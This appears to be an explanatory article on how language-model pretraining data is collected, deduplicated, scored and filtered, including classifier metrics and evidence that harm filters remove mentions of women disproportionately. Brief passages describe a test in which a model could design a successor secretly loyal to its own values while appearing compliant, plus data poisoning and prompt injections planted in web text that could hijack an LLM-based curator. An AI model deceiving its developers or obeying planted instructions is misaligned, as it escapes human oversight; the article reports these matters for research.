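# Filtering pretraining data, and how hostile web text affects language models

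## What is pretraining data, and why does anyone filter it?

Pretraining data is the text from which a large language model gets most of its knowledge and its command of language. Most of this text comes from the public web. It runs to trillions of words, more than any team of people could read, so developers rely on software to decide which documents a model trains on. Filtering in the narrow sense means removing documents, but the term can also cover every choice about what to keep, how often to use it and in what form.

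Those choices matter because of how pretraining works. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are the units that software splits text into before a model processes it, and OpenAI puts the average at about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each guess, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true or decent, so a model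 lowers it by predicting the next word of an insult just as it does by predicting the next word of an encyclopaedia, and it picks up the patterns of both.

The largest single source of this text is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. It publishes a free snapshot of the web about once a month. The August 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages and 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content, as Paris, Nagel and colleagues reported in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Only 0.7 billion of its addresses were new to the archive. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. Common Crawl text makes up 85.3% of Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, according to Barolo. Developers also add code, digitised books,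 academic papers, encyclopaedias and, increasingly, text generated by other models.

### The stages of training

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the usual order of training. The largest model was first pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. In midtraining, which came next, the model still learned to predict the next token, but the team chose the data more carefully and included more long documents, reasoning and records of models carrying out tasks. These two stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave reliably as an assistant.

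In post-training, the last stage, the team first used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the outcomes, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on demonstrations of good answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives comparable token counts for two other open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3.

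| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion, without reinforcement learning |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |

By these counts, post-training makes up less than 2% of the tokens in every case. A small amount of well-aimed training can still change how a model answers nearly everything. But Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Pretraining* that, because of this imbalance, tendencies a model acquires early may be hard to overwrite later, so the content of the pretraining corpus deserves attention.

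### What a curator can do with a document

Suppose a crawl picks up a forum thread in which a man boasts of cheating his customers. The curator, meaning the person or program that decides what to do with the thread, can keep it or delete it. The curator can also downweight it, so that it appears in training less often than its natural share, or upsample it, so that it appears more often. Other options are to label the thread, which means keeping it with a tag that marks it as deceptive, or to have a language model rewrite it, for instance as a neutral account of how the fraud worked.

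If the number of training tokens is fixed, removing some documents means repeating others. To build a corpus with very little text about AI systems, Tice and colleagues used a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. They replaced the flagged documents with repeats of documents that had passed, which kept the corpus at 500 billion tokens but left 453.5 billion distinct tokens. In a different run, they deleted nothing and added invented news stories, research papers and fiction about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of the total.

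*Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* (Clarke, 2024) proposes combining deletion with rewriting. An existing language model scores each passage from 0 to 100 for an unwanted trait, such as deception. The method deletes passages that score above a high threshold, has the model rewrite those between that threshold and a lower one, and leaves the rest unchanged. Clarke estimated that this would cost roughly 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The paper includes a small software demonstration, but Clarke did not train a model on the output.

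### Reasons for filtering

The oldest and most common reason for filtering is to improve quality. A raw crawl is full of menus, spam, duplicated pages and garbled text, and a developer who can train on only part of it wants the best part. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto note in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) that DCLM-Baseline, a widely used research corpus, keeps about 1% of the Common Crawl text it started from. Their experiments cast doubt on how long this kind of filtering will make sense. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Filtered data gave better results when computing power was scarce, but with a large enough model and enough passes over the data, the unfiltered sample did better than all five filtered versions. The experiments mainly measured how well the models predicted text,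 so the result applies to filtering for quality, not to filtering for other reasons.

Developers also filter data for legal and privacy reasons. The developers of Beam, a language model released in 2026, removed sensitive personal information, sexual content and near-duplicates from their corpus, partly so that the model would not memorise passages, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Copyright restricts what developers may collect. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (GPAI means general-purpose AI) commit not to circumvent effective technological protection measures when they crawl the web. Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received from publishers.

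Some developers filter to keep a model from learning dangerous information, such as details that would help someone build a biological weapon. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts this with the more usual approach of letting the model learn such information and then training it to refuse.

The last reason for filtering is that a model trained on enough examples of cruelty, manipulation or scheming may become more likely to behave the same way.

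One filter cannot serve all of these purposes. For example, a quality filter would give a high score to a well-written, accurate weapons manual and a low score to a harmless but misspelled argument about football.

### Capability and propensity

Dangerous knowledge and bad behaviour need different tests because they concern different properties of a model. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a subject can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. Regulators have adopted this distinction. The law firm BCLP, in its summary of the EU code, gives offensive cyber capabilities as an example of a capability, and lawlessness and discriminatory bias as examples of propensities.

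Writing a program that breaks into a server is a capability, which an evaluator can test by setting the task and checking whether the program works. To test a propensity, Tice and colleagues asked their models 4,174 questions. One asks the model to imagine that it is designing its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the goals its developers specified, or loyal to the model's own values while appearing to follow the specification. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned option, averaged over eight prompt layouts. Because neither choice takes any special skill, a weak model can pick the misaligned option more often than a very capable one.

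### Hostile, depicted and planted text

Text that may push a model towards bad behaviour comes from three different kinds of adversarial source, and a filter that catches text from one may miss text from the others.

Hostile speech is text whose writer is being abusive, and it can often be recognized by its vocabulary. The standard example in research is 4chan, an anonymous and barely moderated forum. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 4chan as a stand-in for almost completely toxic data.

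Other documents depict misconduct without engaging in it. Examples include novels about swindlers, reports of fraud trials, and stories about murderous computers such as HAL 9000. Tice and colleagues also include technical papers on AI safety, which describe scheming and deceptive AIs at length in order to prevent them. Such writing may be sober in tone and good in purpose, but the pattern of behaviour it describes might still do harm.

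Some people plant text on the web to influence language models. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 files named llms.txt, which website owners write for language models to read, from its July 2026 crawl. A few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take control of a model when it reads the page. Prompt injections target models already in use, but the crawl collects them too. Planting text to influence training itself is usually called data poisoning, and the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists it among the risks that set AI apart from other software. A competent attacker has good reason to make planted text look ordinary.

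### How to measure a filter

Most filters that go beyond simple rules use a classifier, a program that gives each document a label or a score. Researchers judge it by comparing its output with human labels. Take 100 documents, of which people have judged 20 to be harmful:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Classifier passes it | 5 | 70 | 75 |
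| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The classifier labels 85 documents correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would label 80 correctly. Other measures are therefore more informative than the number of correct labels.

Precision is the share of flagged documents that deserved it: 15 / 25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier caught: 15 / 20 = 0.75. Flagging more freely usually raises recall and lowers precision. F1 combines the two in a single number that stays low if either of them is low:

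F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

Precision also depends on how common harmful text is, and in a real crawl it may be much rarer than one document in five.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful document a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The 20 harmful and 80 harmless documents in the table form 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If the only scores are "flag" and "pass", the harmful document scores higher in 15 × 70 = 1,050 pairs and ties in (15 × 10) + (5 × 70) = 500, so AUROC is (1,050 + 250) / 1,600 = 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Classifiers usually produce finer scores, and AUROC then covers every threshold a developer might choose.

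Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond chance. Here the classifier is one labeller and the human judges are the other, and they agree on 85% of the documents. The classifier calls 25% of documents harmful and the humans call 20% harmful. If both assigned labels at random at those rates, they would still agree on 65% of the documents, since (0.25 × 0.20) + (0.75 × 0.80) = 0.65.

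Kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

More often, researchers compute kappa for two people, to check whether a category is clear enough to label. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students decide whether each of 500 web sentences should be removed. The students also agreed 85% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.46. Together, these figures imply that the students would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance.

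### Should a model learn from bad text?

People who work on training data disagree about whether filtering for behaviour is a good idea. Clarke argues that a model that never trains on deception or power-seeking should be less capable of either. If it does learn them, the harmful knowledge remains latent after post-training, and a cleverly built prompt may bring it out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly argues that the safety fine-tuning provides can be fragile, so it may be better if a model never acquires a dangerous capability.

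Li and colleagues begin from nearly the same premise but reach the opposite conclusion. They cite research showing that alignment training bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic text without removing them. If later training cannot remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, they reason, the model should learn enough about toxicity to form a clear internal representation of it, which developers can then find and suppress. They think models are somewhat like people, who often give offence because they do not know all the ways a remark can offend. Their experiments with 4chan text support the idea for toxicity in small models, up to a limit. They also cite earlier work by Longpre and colleagues, in which removing toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering.

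Clarke concedes part of this. A model that has read no deceptive language might be poor at detecting deception, and only experiments can show how large that loss would be. The dispute therefore depends on two empirical questions. One is whether a model can learn to recognise a kind of conduct without becoming more inclined to engage in it, and the other is how far developers can trust post-training to control what a model learned in pretraining. The answers may differ between kinds of text. Few users would miss detailed instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, but a model that moderates a forum or warns pensioners about fraud has to know what abuse and fraud look like.

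## How is raw web text turned into a training corpus?

Before a model trains on web pages, developers run them through a series of programs that extract the text, identify its language, apply simple cleaning rules, delete duplicates and answers to standard tests, score what remains and sort it by topic. The developers then set how often each kind of document will appear in training. Large companies treat their versions of this process as trade secrets. They seem to have switched to their own crawlers, as Hall (2026) notes in *There is no posttraining data commons*, while open projects still rely on Common Crawl.

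*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Datakit, a recent open pipeline, prepared the data for a large training run. Datakit is part of Marin, an Open Athena project that builds language models in public. It started with 18.71 billion documents, containing 25.25 trillion tokens, from 152 existing datasets. A few organisations, including NVIDIA, Hugging Face and the research institute AI2, supplied most of the volume. They had generally extracted and cleaned their web text already, so the first steps are easier to see in other pipelines.

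### From web page to plain text

A crawler receives a web page as HTML, which mixes the text with code for layout, menus, advertisements and cookie notices. An extractor is a program that tries to keep the main text and drop the rest, using clues such as how long a block is and how much of it is links. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compared three popular extractors on Common Crawl and found that running several in parallel yielded substantially more usable text. The choice of extractor also significantly affected how well models handled certain types of content. Curators had long assumed that the popular extractors were interchangeable, because models trained on their output got similar scores on common tests.

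The next program predicts each document's language, usually from short sequences of letters, and the developer drops documents that are in unwanted languages or have low confidence scores. The predictions are least reliable for short posts, slang and pages that mix languages.

Cleaning rules come next. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) sorts them by how much text they remove at a time. Some delete a whole document, for example if it contains "lorem ipsum" placeholder text or has fewer than three sentences. Others delete single lines, such as those containing the word "javascript". A few delete only characters, such as the "[citation needed]" marks in text copied from Wikipedia.

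Every such rule misclassifies some text. The "javascript" rule removes notices about changing browser settings, but also sentences from programming tutorials. FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl, excludes any document in which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. This removes many menus, and probably some poems and chat logs. Hugging Face chose the threshold through extensive manual testing, and it may not suit another corpus or language.

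Henriksson and colleagues also measured what the rules had missed. They had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, label 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents. After some manual correction, about 14% of the lines were labeled low quality, and only 0.74% were labeled offensive or inappropriate. Two people checked 726 lines, and their agreement with the model averaged a kappa of 0.70, though they saw the model's label before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement. The team then trained a classifier on the labels and used it to clean a sample of ten billion tokens. Small models trained on the cleaned sample scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, than those trained on the original sample, and needed up to 25% less data to match them.

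### Removing duplicates and test answers

The same news story, licence text or forum post can appear at thousands of web addresses. Keeping every copy unintentionally upsamples the text, because the model trains on it thousands of times. The pipeline in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation* removes exact copies first, then near-copies. A program can easily find exact copies by computing a short code, called a hash, from each document's full text and looking for matches.

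Near-copies are harder to find, because changing one word changes a document's hash. A standard method breaks each document into overlapping sequences of a few words and defines the similarity *s* of two documents as the number of distinct sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in either one. Comparing every pair of 18.71 billion documents would take about 175 quintillion comparisons, so the program uses a shortcut called MinHash. It computes a hash for every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest value. The smallest value across two documents is equally likely to come from any of their distinct sequences, and their smallest values match only if both documents contain that sequence, so the probability of a match is *s*.

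The program repeats this with many different hash functions and arranges the results in *b* groups of *r* values each. It treats two documents as likely duplicates if all the values match in at least one group, which happens with probability

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 14 groups of eight values, the method catches about 5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5, 77% of pairs at 0.75 and 99% at 0.85. Changing the number or size of the groups shifts the similarity at which the share of pairs caught rises steeply.

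Many open datasets derive from the same crawls, so deduplicating each one separately misses the overlap between them. Datakit searched for duplicates across all 152 datasets together and removed 2.33 billion documents (12%) containing 2.13 trillion tokens (8%). The removed documents were therefore shorter than average.

Decontamination removes text that contains answers to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A model trained on the answers can score well from memory. Held warns that a portion of a dataset labeled for training may contain the test questions of an existing benchmark. Datakit deletes every document that shares a sequence of 13 words with a benchmark, which removed 13.66 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the total. Exact matching misses reworded or translated questions.

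Later steps can make the remaining contamination worse. *Gaperon*, a 2026 paper by Godey and colleagues, found that neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination, probably because pages of exam questions with worked answers closely resemble the text these filters favour.

### Training a quality classifier

Rules about line length cannot separate a clear explanation from a fluent advertisement, so developers train classifiers for that purpose. The developer collects positive examples, which represent good text, and negative examples, which are often ordinary pages from the crawl. In a simple version, the program turns each document into a list of numbers *x*, for instance by averaging numbers that stand for its words, and computes

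p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + c))

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the document belongs with the positive examples. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *c* to lower the same kind of loss used to train language models, but for the right label instead of the right token. The classifier then scores every document in the crawl by how closely it resembles the positive examples, so the choice of those examples largely determines what "quality" means.

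The positive examples for DCLM-Baseline, the research corpus that keeps about 1% of its original Common Crawl text, came from two sources. *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) lists them as OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and high-scoring posts from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The negative examples came from RefinedWeb, a corpus whose makers had applied language filtering, cleaning rules and deduplication but no quality classifier.

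Reddit users' votes had also helped select web pages for an earlier corpus. In 2019, OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. Those votes selected the linked pages, not the conversations around them. DCLM-Baseline instead used the posts themselves as the standard for quality, so a page from any website could pass by resembling them.

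The Dolma and RedPajama-V2 teams used a language model trained to identify text like Wikipedia's. They scored each document by its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, and dropped the documents with the highest scores. For FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 3 to judge the educational value of pages and kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. None of these scores directly measures hostility or deceit.

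The last decision is where to set the cut-off. Developers commonly train small models on data selected in different ways and keep the version whose models score best, so the cut-off depends on the tests they chose. *Nemotron-CC* reports that the classifiers behind DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu removed about 90% of the data that reached them. The 1% figure for DCLM-Baseline is lower than the remaining 10% because it counts losses at every step.

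Strict filtering leaves less text than modern training runs use. Recent models with public weights train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, according to Held, but the strictest corpora hold only a few trillion. One solution is to use the good documents several times. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) concluded that repeating heavily filtered data is better than using a larger corpus of lower quality. Su and colleagues instead combined several classifiers, relied less on cleaning rules and had a language model rephrase some of the text. Their corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic, according to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*.

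*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) reports that a model with a billion parameters, trained on selected data, needed as little as 15% of the training tokens to match a baseline on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But faster training does not prove that the final model is better. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects mathematically. Curation can improve the best attainable result only if the uncurated training data and the developer's target have different objectives. Otherwise, it only lets the model reach the same result with less data. The paper proposes that developers check for this difference before curating by training a baseline on uncurated data and comparing its loss on that data with its loss on the target.

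### Topics and sampling weights

Datakit sorts documents into groups and sets a sampling weight for each group instead of using one cut-off. Held justifies this by arguing that relatively poor documents are still useful, since much of the text a model will be given in use is messy, and that some excellent documents should be repeated many times.

To sort documents by topic, a model converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for documents on similar subjects. Software then divides the documents into 40 topics without human labels. A separate quality scorer, trained on labelled examples, puts each document in one of five bands, which makes 200 buckets across the 40 topics. The thresholds differ for prose, code and mathematics, because good code would score poorly by the standards for prose.

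The team then needed 200 weights, which no one could work out by reading samples. They ran just over 1,000 small training experiments, each with a different mixture of the buckets, and tested the resulting models on benchmarks. They fitted a regression to the results to predict how well a model would score with untried weights, and used the predictions to guide the final mixture. The regression had only about five experiments for each weight, and the method assumes that a mixture that works for a small model will also work for a large one.

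A useful regression also has to allow for diminishing returns, or for buckets that work better in combination. If it were a simple sum, with each bucket adding a fixed amount to the score per unit of weight, the best mixture would consist entirely of the best bucket.

A bucket's weight and size determine how often the model trains on each document in it. Marin's largest run, for a model with 535 billion parameters, uses 18 trillion tokens, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), so a weight of 1% corresponds to 180 billion tokens. At that weight, the model would go through a bucket of 50 billion tokens 3.6 times. It would never see four-fifths of a bucket of 900 billion tokens, so a low weight can remove as much text as a filter does.

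The best weights depend on the benchmarks used. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages by topic and format, and found that more science and technology pages helped on MMLU, while more tutorials helped on HellaSwag. Datakit's regression likewise predicts benchmark performance. A bucket full of forum quarrels could therefore get a weight near zero or a high one, depending on how it affected the scores, without anyone checking how the quarrels affect the model's behaviour.

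### Traces in the trained model

Different teams make broadly similar choices at each step, but the resulting corpora can still be told apart. Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model to identify which of three corpora a passage came from. The corpora were FineWeb, RefinedWeb and C4 (an older corpus from an April 2019 crawl), and all three had gone through similar language filtering, cleaning rules and deduplication. The model was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When it only had to distinguish C4 from FineWeb, it was right about 87% of the time. Two machine-learning researchers, given 100 passages and unlimited time, averaged 63%.

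To find out which differences the classifier used, Mansour and Heckel altered the passages from C4 and FineWeb and retrained it. They also tried a much simpler classifier that used only word counts. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| What the classifier had to work with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original passages | 87.4% |
| Passages a language model had rewritten sentence by sentence | 83.2% |
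| Passages it had rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Passages it had rewritten with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Original wording without line breaks, lists and similar formatting | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting explains much of the difference, and vocabulary and subject matter also contribute. Some of the rest may be unrelated to filtering. C4 comes from one month's crawl and FineWeb from 96 crawls, so the passages also differ in when people wrote them.

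These traces survive training. Mansour and Heckel generated text with models trained on DCLM-Baseline, RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu, then applied a classifier trained only on the original corpora. The classifier identified the right corpus for 89.15% of the generated passages, compared with 89.76% of passages from the corpora themselves. These corpora are unusually distinctive, since the extractor used for DCLM-Baseline inserts many extra line breaks and FineWeb-Edu consists mostly of educational writing. A later version of the paper, *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, adds that such traces can make it harder to generalise from one corpus to another.

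The experiments looked at style and subject matter and did not test whether the models behaved better or worse. But a model that reproduces an extractor's line breaks could plausibly pick up a corpus's tone in the same way.

### Curation by a language model

Most of these steps are crude because they must use little enough compute to run on billions of pages. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) replaces both the extractor and the filters with a language model. Given a page's raw HTML and a written specification of useful training data, the model either turns the page into clean text or discards it.

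This method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's from the same pool of Common Crawl pages. Liang trained models with 157 million, one billion and 2.9 billion parameters on the resulting data and measured their bits per byte, which is the loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the number of bytes in the text. This measure does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Lower is better, and the new data improved on both older methods by up to 12.9%.

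A language model has to process the code of every page and write out the text it keeps, which takes too much computation to be practical for the whole web. Liang therefore trained a cascade of three much smaller programs to imitate the large model. One is FastText, a very fast word-based classifier, and the other two are neural networks with 26 million and 68 million parameters. The cascade matched 94.6% of the large model's decisions about what to keep. That figure is hard to judge alone, because if the large model discards most pages, a program that discarded everything would also match most of its decisions.

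Results from the trained models are better evidence. Training on the cascade's data lowered the best bits-per-byte results for the two larger models by a further 5.3% to 9.1%. Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens, enough for a large training run without much repetition.

A written specification is also much easier to change than a classifier's training examples. A developer could ask the model to discard manipulative sales pages as easily as broken menus, although the reported gains measure how well a model predicts text, not how it behaves. The method may also create a new weakness, because a curator that processes raw HTML could follow a prompt injection contained in a page.

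## How do developers remove harmful text, and what else do they remove with it?

Developers remove harmful text with lists of blocked web addresses and words, classifiers, and language models prompted to judge text, often in combination. All these methods delete some harmless text and miss some harmful text, and their mistakes affect some subjects and groups of people more than others.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the filtering methods they found into eight strategies. They count text as harmful if it could hurt groups vulnerable to discrimination. Under their definition, a corpus can harm a group by portraying it badly or by leaving it out, so a filter may reduce one harm and increase the other.

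| Strategy | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Trains only on sources that researchers already trust | BERT, trained on Wikipedia and books |
| Document seeding | Picks web pages by a rule of thumb | OpenWebText, built from links that Reddit users upvoted |
| Quality filtering | Drops documents that differ too much from a trusted set | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | Drops text that a classifier scores as toxic | The Pile and Dolma |
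| Rules | Drops text that contains listed words or fits a pattern | C4 |
| Address lists | Drops pages from listed websites | RefinedWeb |
| Human involvement | Asks people to choose websites or label examples | ROOTS, the corpus for the BLOOM model |
| Safety policy | Filters by an in-house policy | Gemini |

Developers who rely on authoritative sources, seeding or quality filtering to keep out harmful text assume that good text is also safe, because none of these methods checks for harm directly. Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests contradict that assumption.

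### How each kind of filter goes wrong

Filtering with a blocklist of web addresses takes the least computation, because a program can drop a page without processing its text. The RefinedWeb team compiled its blocklist semi-automatically. A blocklist treats every page on a website alike, so it removes a recipe thread on a hateful forum and misses abusive comments under a newspaper article. It also misses any site that appeared after someone compiled it. The ROOTS team instead held hackathons where researchers chose which websites to include. This keeps out harmful sites that nobody knows about, but also good sites that nobody thought of.

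A word blocklist flags any text that contains a listed word, whatever the word means in context, so it catches sex education, court reports and novels along with pornography and abuse. It misses harmful text written in polite language, such as a scam letter.

The best-known case is C4, which Google researchers built from Common Crawl and released in 2020. They filtered it with a list of obscene words from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. They also released an unfiltered version, which made it easier for outsiders to study the filters' effects. In 2021, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Dodge and colleagues found that C4's filtering was associated with fewer terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. Matching words alone predictably has this effect, because a list aimed at pornography contains words that also appear in sober writing about sexuality. The filter therefore removes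 the most text by or about the people who most often write or appear in such pages.

Toxicity classifiers base their scores on more than single words. Perspective API, the most widely used, returns the probability that a text is toxic. Developers of smaller projects often use profanity-check, a free program, or train a FastText model on labelled comments, as the Dolma team did. Such a classifier may give a high score to text in a dialect or on a subject that often appeared next to insults in its training examples. Unusually, the Dolma team checked how its classifier treated different dialects of English.

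These classifiers also disagree about what is toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran all three on the same web text. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. The other two caught most of what Perspective caught, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged, so a developer who switches from one to the other removes largely different text. Thresholds account for some of the disagreement, since the study required a probability of at least 0.8 from Perspective and profanity-check. But FastText and profanity-check flagged similar numbers of sentences, so strictness doesn't explain their small overlap.

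A large language model can judge a document against a written definition of harm, as in Clarke's proposal to score passages for deception. Running such a model over a whole crawl is expensive, so developers can train a small classifier to imitate it, as Liang did for general curation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes this method in detail for quality filtering. Reflection, the company that built Beam, had a language model label several hundred thousand documents and trained a small classifier on the labels. For testing, staff chose and hand-labelled a small set of difficult documents, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. On this set, the large model's labels agreed with the staff's with a kappa of 0.82, and the small classifier had an AUROC of 0.91. The public classifiers behind DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu had AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.52, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

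The same method would work for harm, but the small classifier would learn the judge's mistakes and add its own. An ambiguous instruction to the judge, such as one that does not distinguish discussing a crime from endorsing it, would affect every document in the corpus.

### Combining a cheap filter with a careful one

In a two-stage system, a filter that uses little compute flags suspicious documents, and a more thorough one checks only those. The second stage matters because harmful text is rare. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) reports that a 2021 study by Luccioni and Viviano found hate speech on 2% to 6% of Common Crawl pages.

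In a hypothetical set of 10,000 documents, 2% are harmful. A classifier flags 75% of the harmful documents and 12.5% of the harmless ones. A language model then checks the flagged documents and labels 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones as harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 200 | 9,800 | | |
| Classifier flags | 150 | 1,225 | 11% | 75% |
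| Language model confirms | 135 | 61 | 69% | 67.5% |

The classifier alone would delete about eight harmless documents for every harmful one. With the second stage, most deletions are correct, and the expensive model has to process only 1,375 documents instead of 10,000. But that model never receives the 50 harmful documents that the classifier missed, so the second stage can lower recall but can't raise it. A developer who wants high recall has to set the classifier to flag documents very freely and run the expensive model on more of them.

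Another way to combine two signals is to delete a document only if both are bad. Reflection did this for web pages about code, applying some rules only to pages with a low quality score. This protects good pages that break a rule, but keeps any bad page that passes either test.

### Who disappears from the corpus

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven of these filters on pages from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot to find out who is mentioned less after filtering. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each and used software to find people's names. They matched the names to Wikipedia articles, and then to a database of 10.8 million people they had built mainly from Wikidata, which records gender, birthplace and occupation. This gave an average of 128,025 mentions per sample.

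They divided the people into Western men, Western women, post-colonial men and post-colonial women. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Then they applied each filter to the text that mentioned these people and counted the mentions it removed.

Two of the filters were word lists: the Shutterstock list and a version of Hatebase, a list of hateful terms. Three were the toxicity classifiers described above. The last two were quality filters that kept documents resembling either Wikipedia or OpenWebText.

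| Filter | Western women | Post-colonial women | Western men | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mentions before filtering* | *22,185* | *5,292* | *85,276* | *15,272* |
| Shutterstock word list | −4.2% | −3.0% | −2.3% | −1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | −0.5% | −0.9% | −0.4% | −0.6% |
| Perspective API | −0.13% | −0.11% | −0.11% | −0.11% |
| FastText classifier | −0.9% | −0.7% | −0.3% | −0.3% |
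| profanity-check | −0.89% | −0.52% | −0.21% | −0.22% |
| Quality: like Wikipedia | −12.7% | −11.2% | −15.1% | −17.2% |
| Quality: like OpenWebText | −33.1% | −33.4% | −44.6% | −42.6% |

All five filters that target harm removed a larger share of the mentions of women as a whole than of the mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically increase the underrepresentation of women, who were already rare in the samples.

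The size of the effect varies a lot between filters. With FastText and profanity-check, Western women lost mentions at three to four times the rate of Western men. With Perspective, the gap was about four mentions per sample. The Shutterstock list removed the most text of the five filters, but women's share of all mentions fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%. A developer who deletes a whole page because of one flagged sentence would lose more.

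The Hatebase list removed mentions of post-colonial people at higher rates than mentions of Western people of the same gender, but the Shutterstock list did the opposite. The evidence that harm filters reduce the presence of vulnerable groups is therefore stronger for women than for post-colonial people.

The matched words help explain the difference between the lists. The Shutterstock list mostly caught sexual terms such as "porn" and "nude". The most common matches for Hatebase included "slave" and "blacks", which appear in many historical texts, and "married to", which appears in almost any biography. Hatebase's compilers presumably had a hateful phrase in mind, but a program that only matches words cannot separate hateful uses from ordinary ones.

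Some of the deletions were probably intended, judging by the occupations of the people mentioned. The men whose mentions the filters removed had much the same occupations as men in the full samples. Among Western women, pornographic actors lost the most mentions, and "model" was among the five most affected occupations for post-colonial women. Neither occupation was among the five most common for its group. Many developers want to remove pornography, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing a specific kind of harm is not necessarily bad. But the removal still changes how often, and in what roles, the remaining text mentions women.

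The method covers only people with Wikipedia articles, so it does not measure how often a filter deletes pages about women, immigrants or gay people in general, or pages they wrote. Those losses could be much larger, since a toxicity classifier is more likely to flag text for a group's name or dialect than for a politician's name. The study also involved no model training, so it cannot show whether losing these mentions changes a model's output about women.

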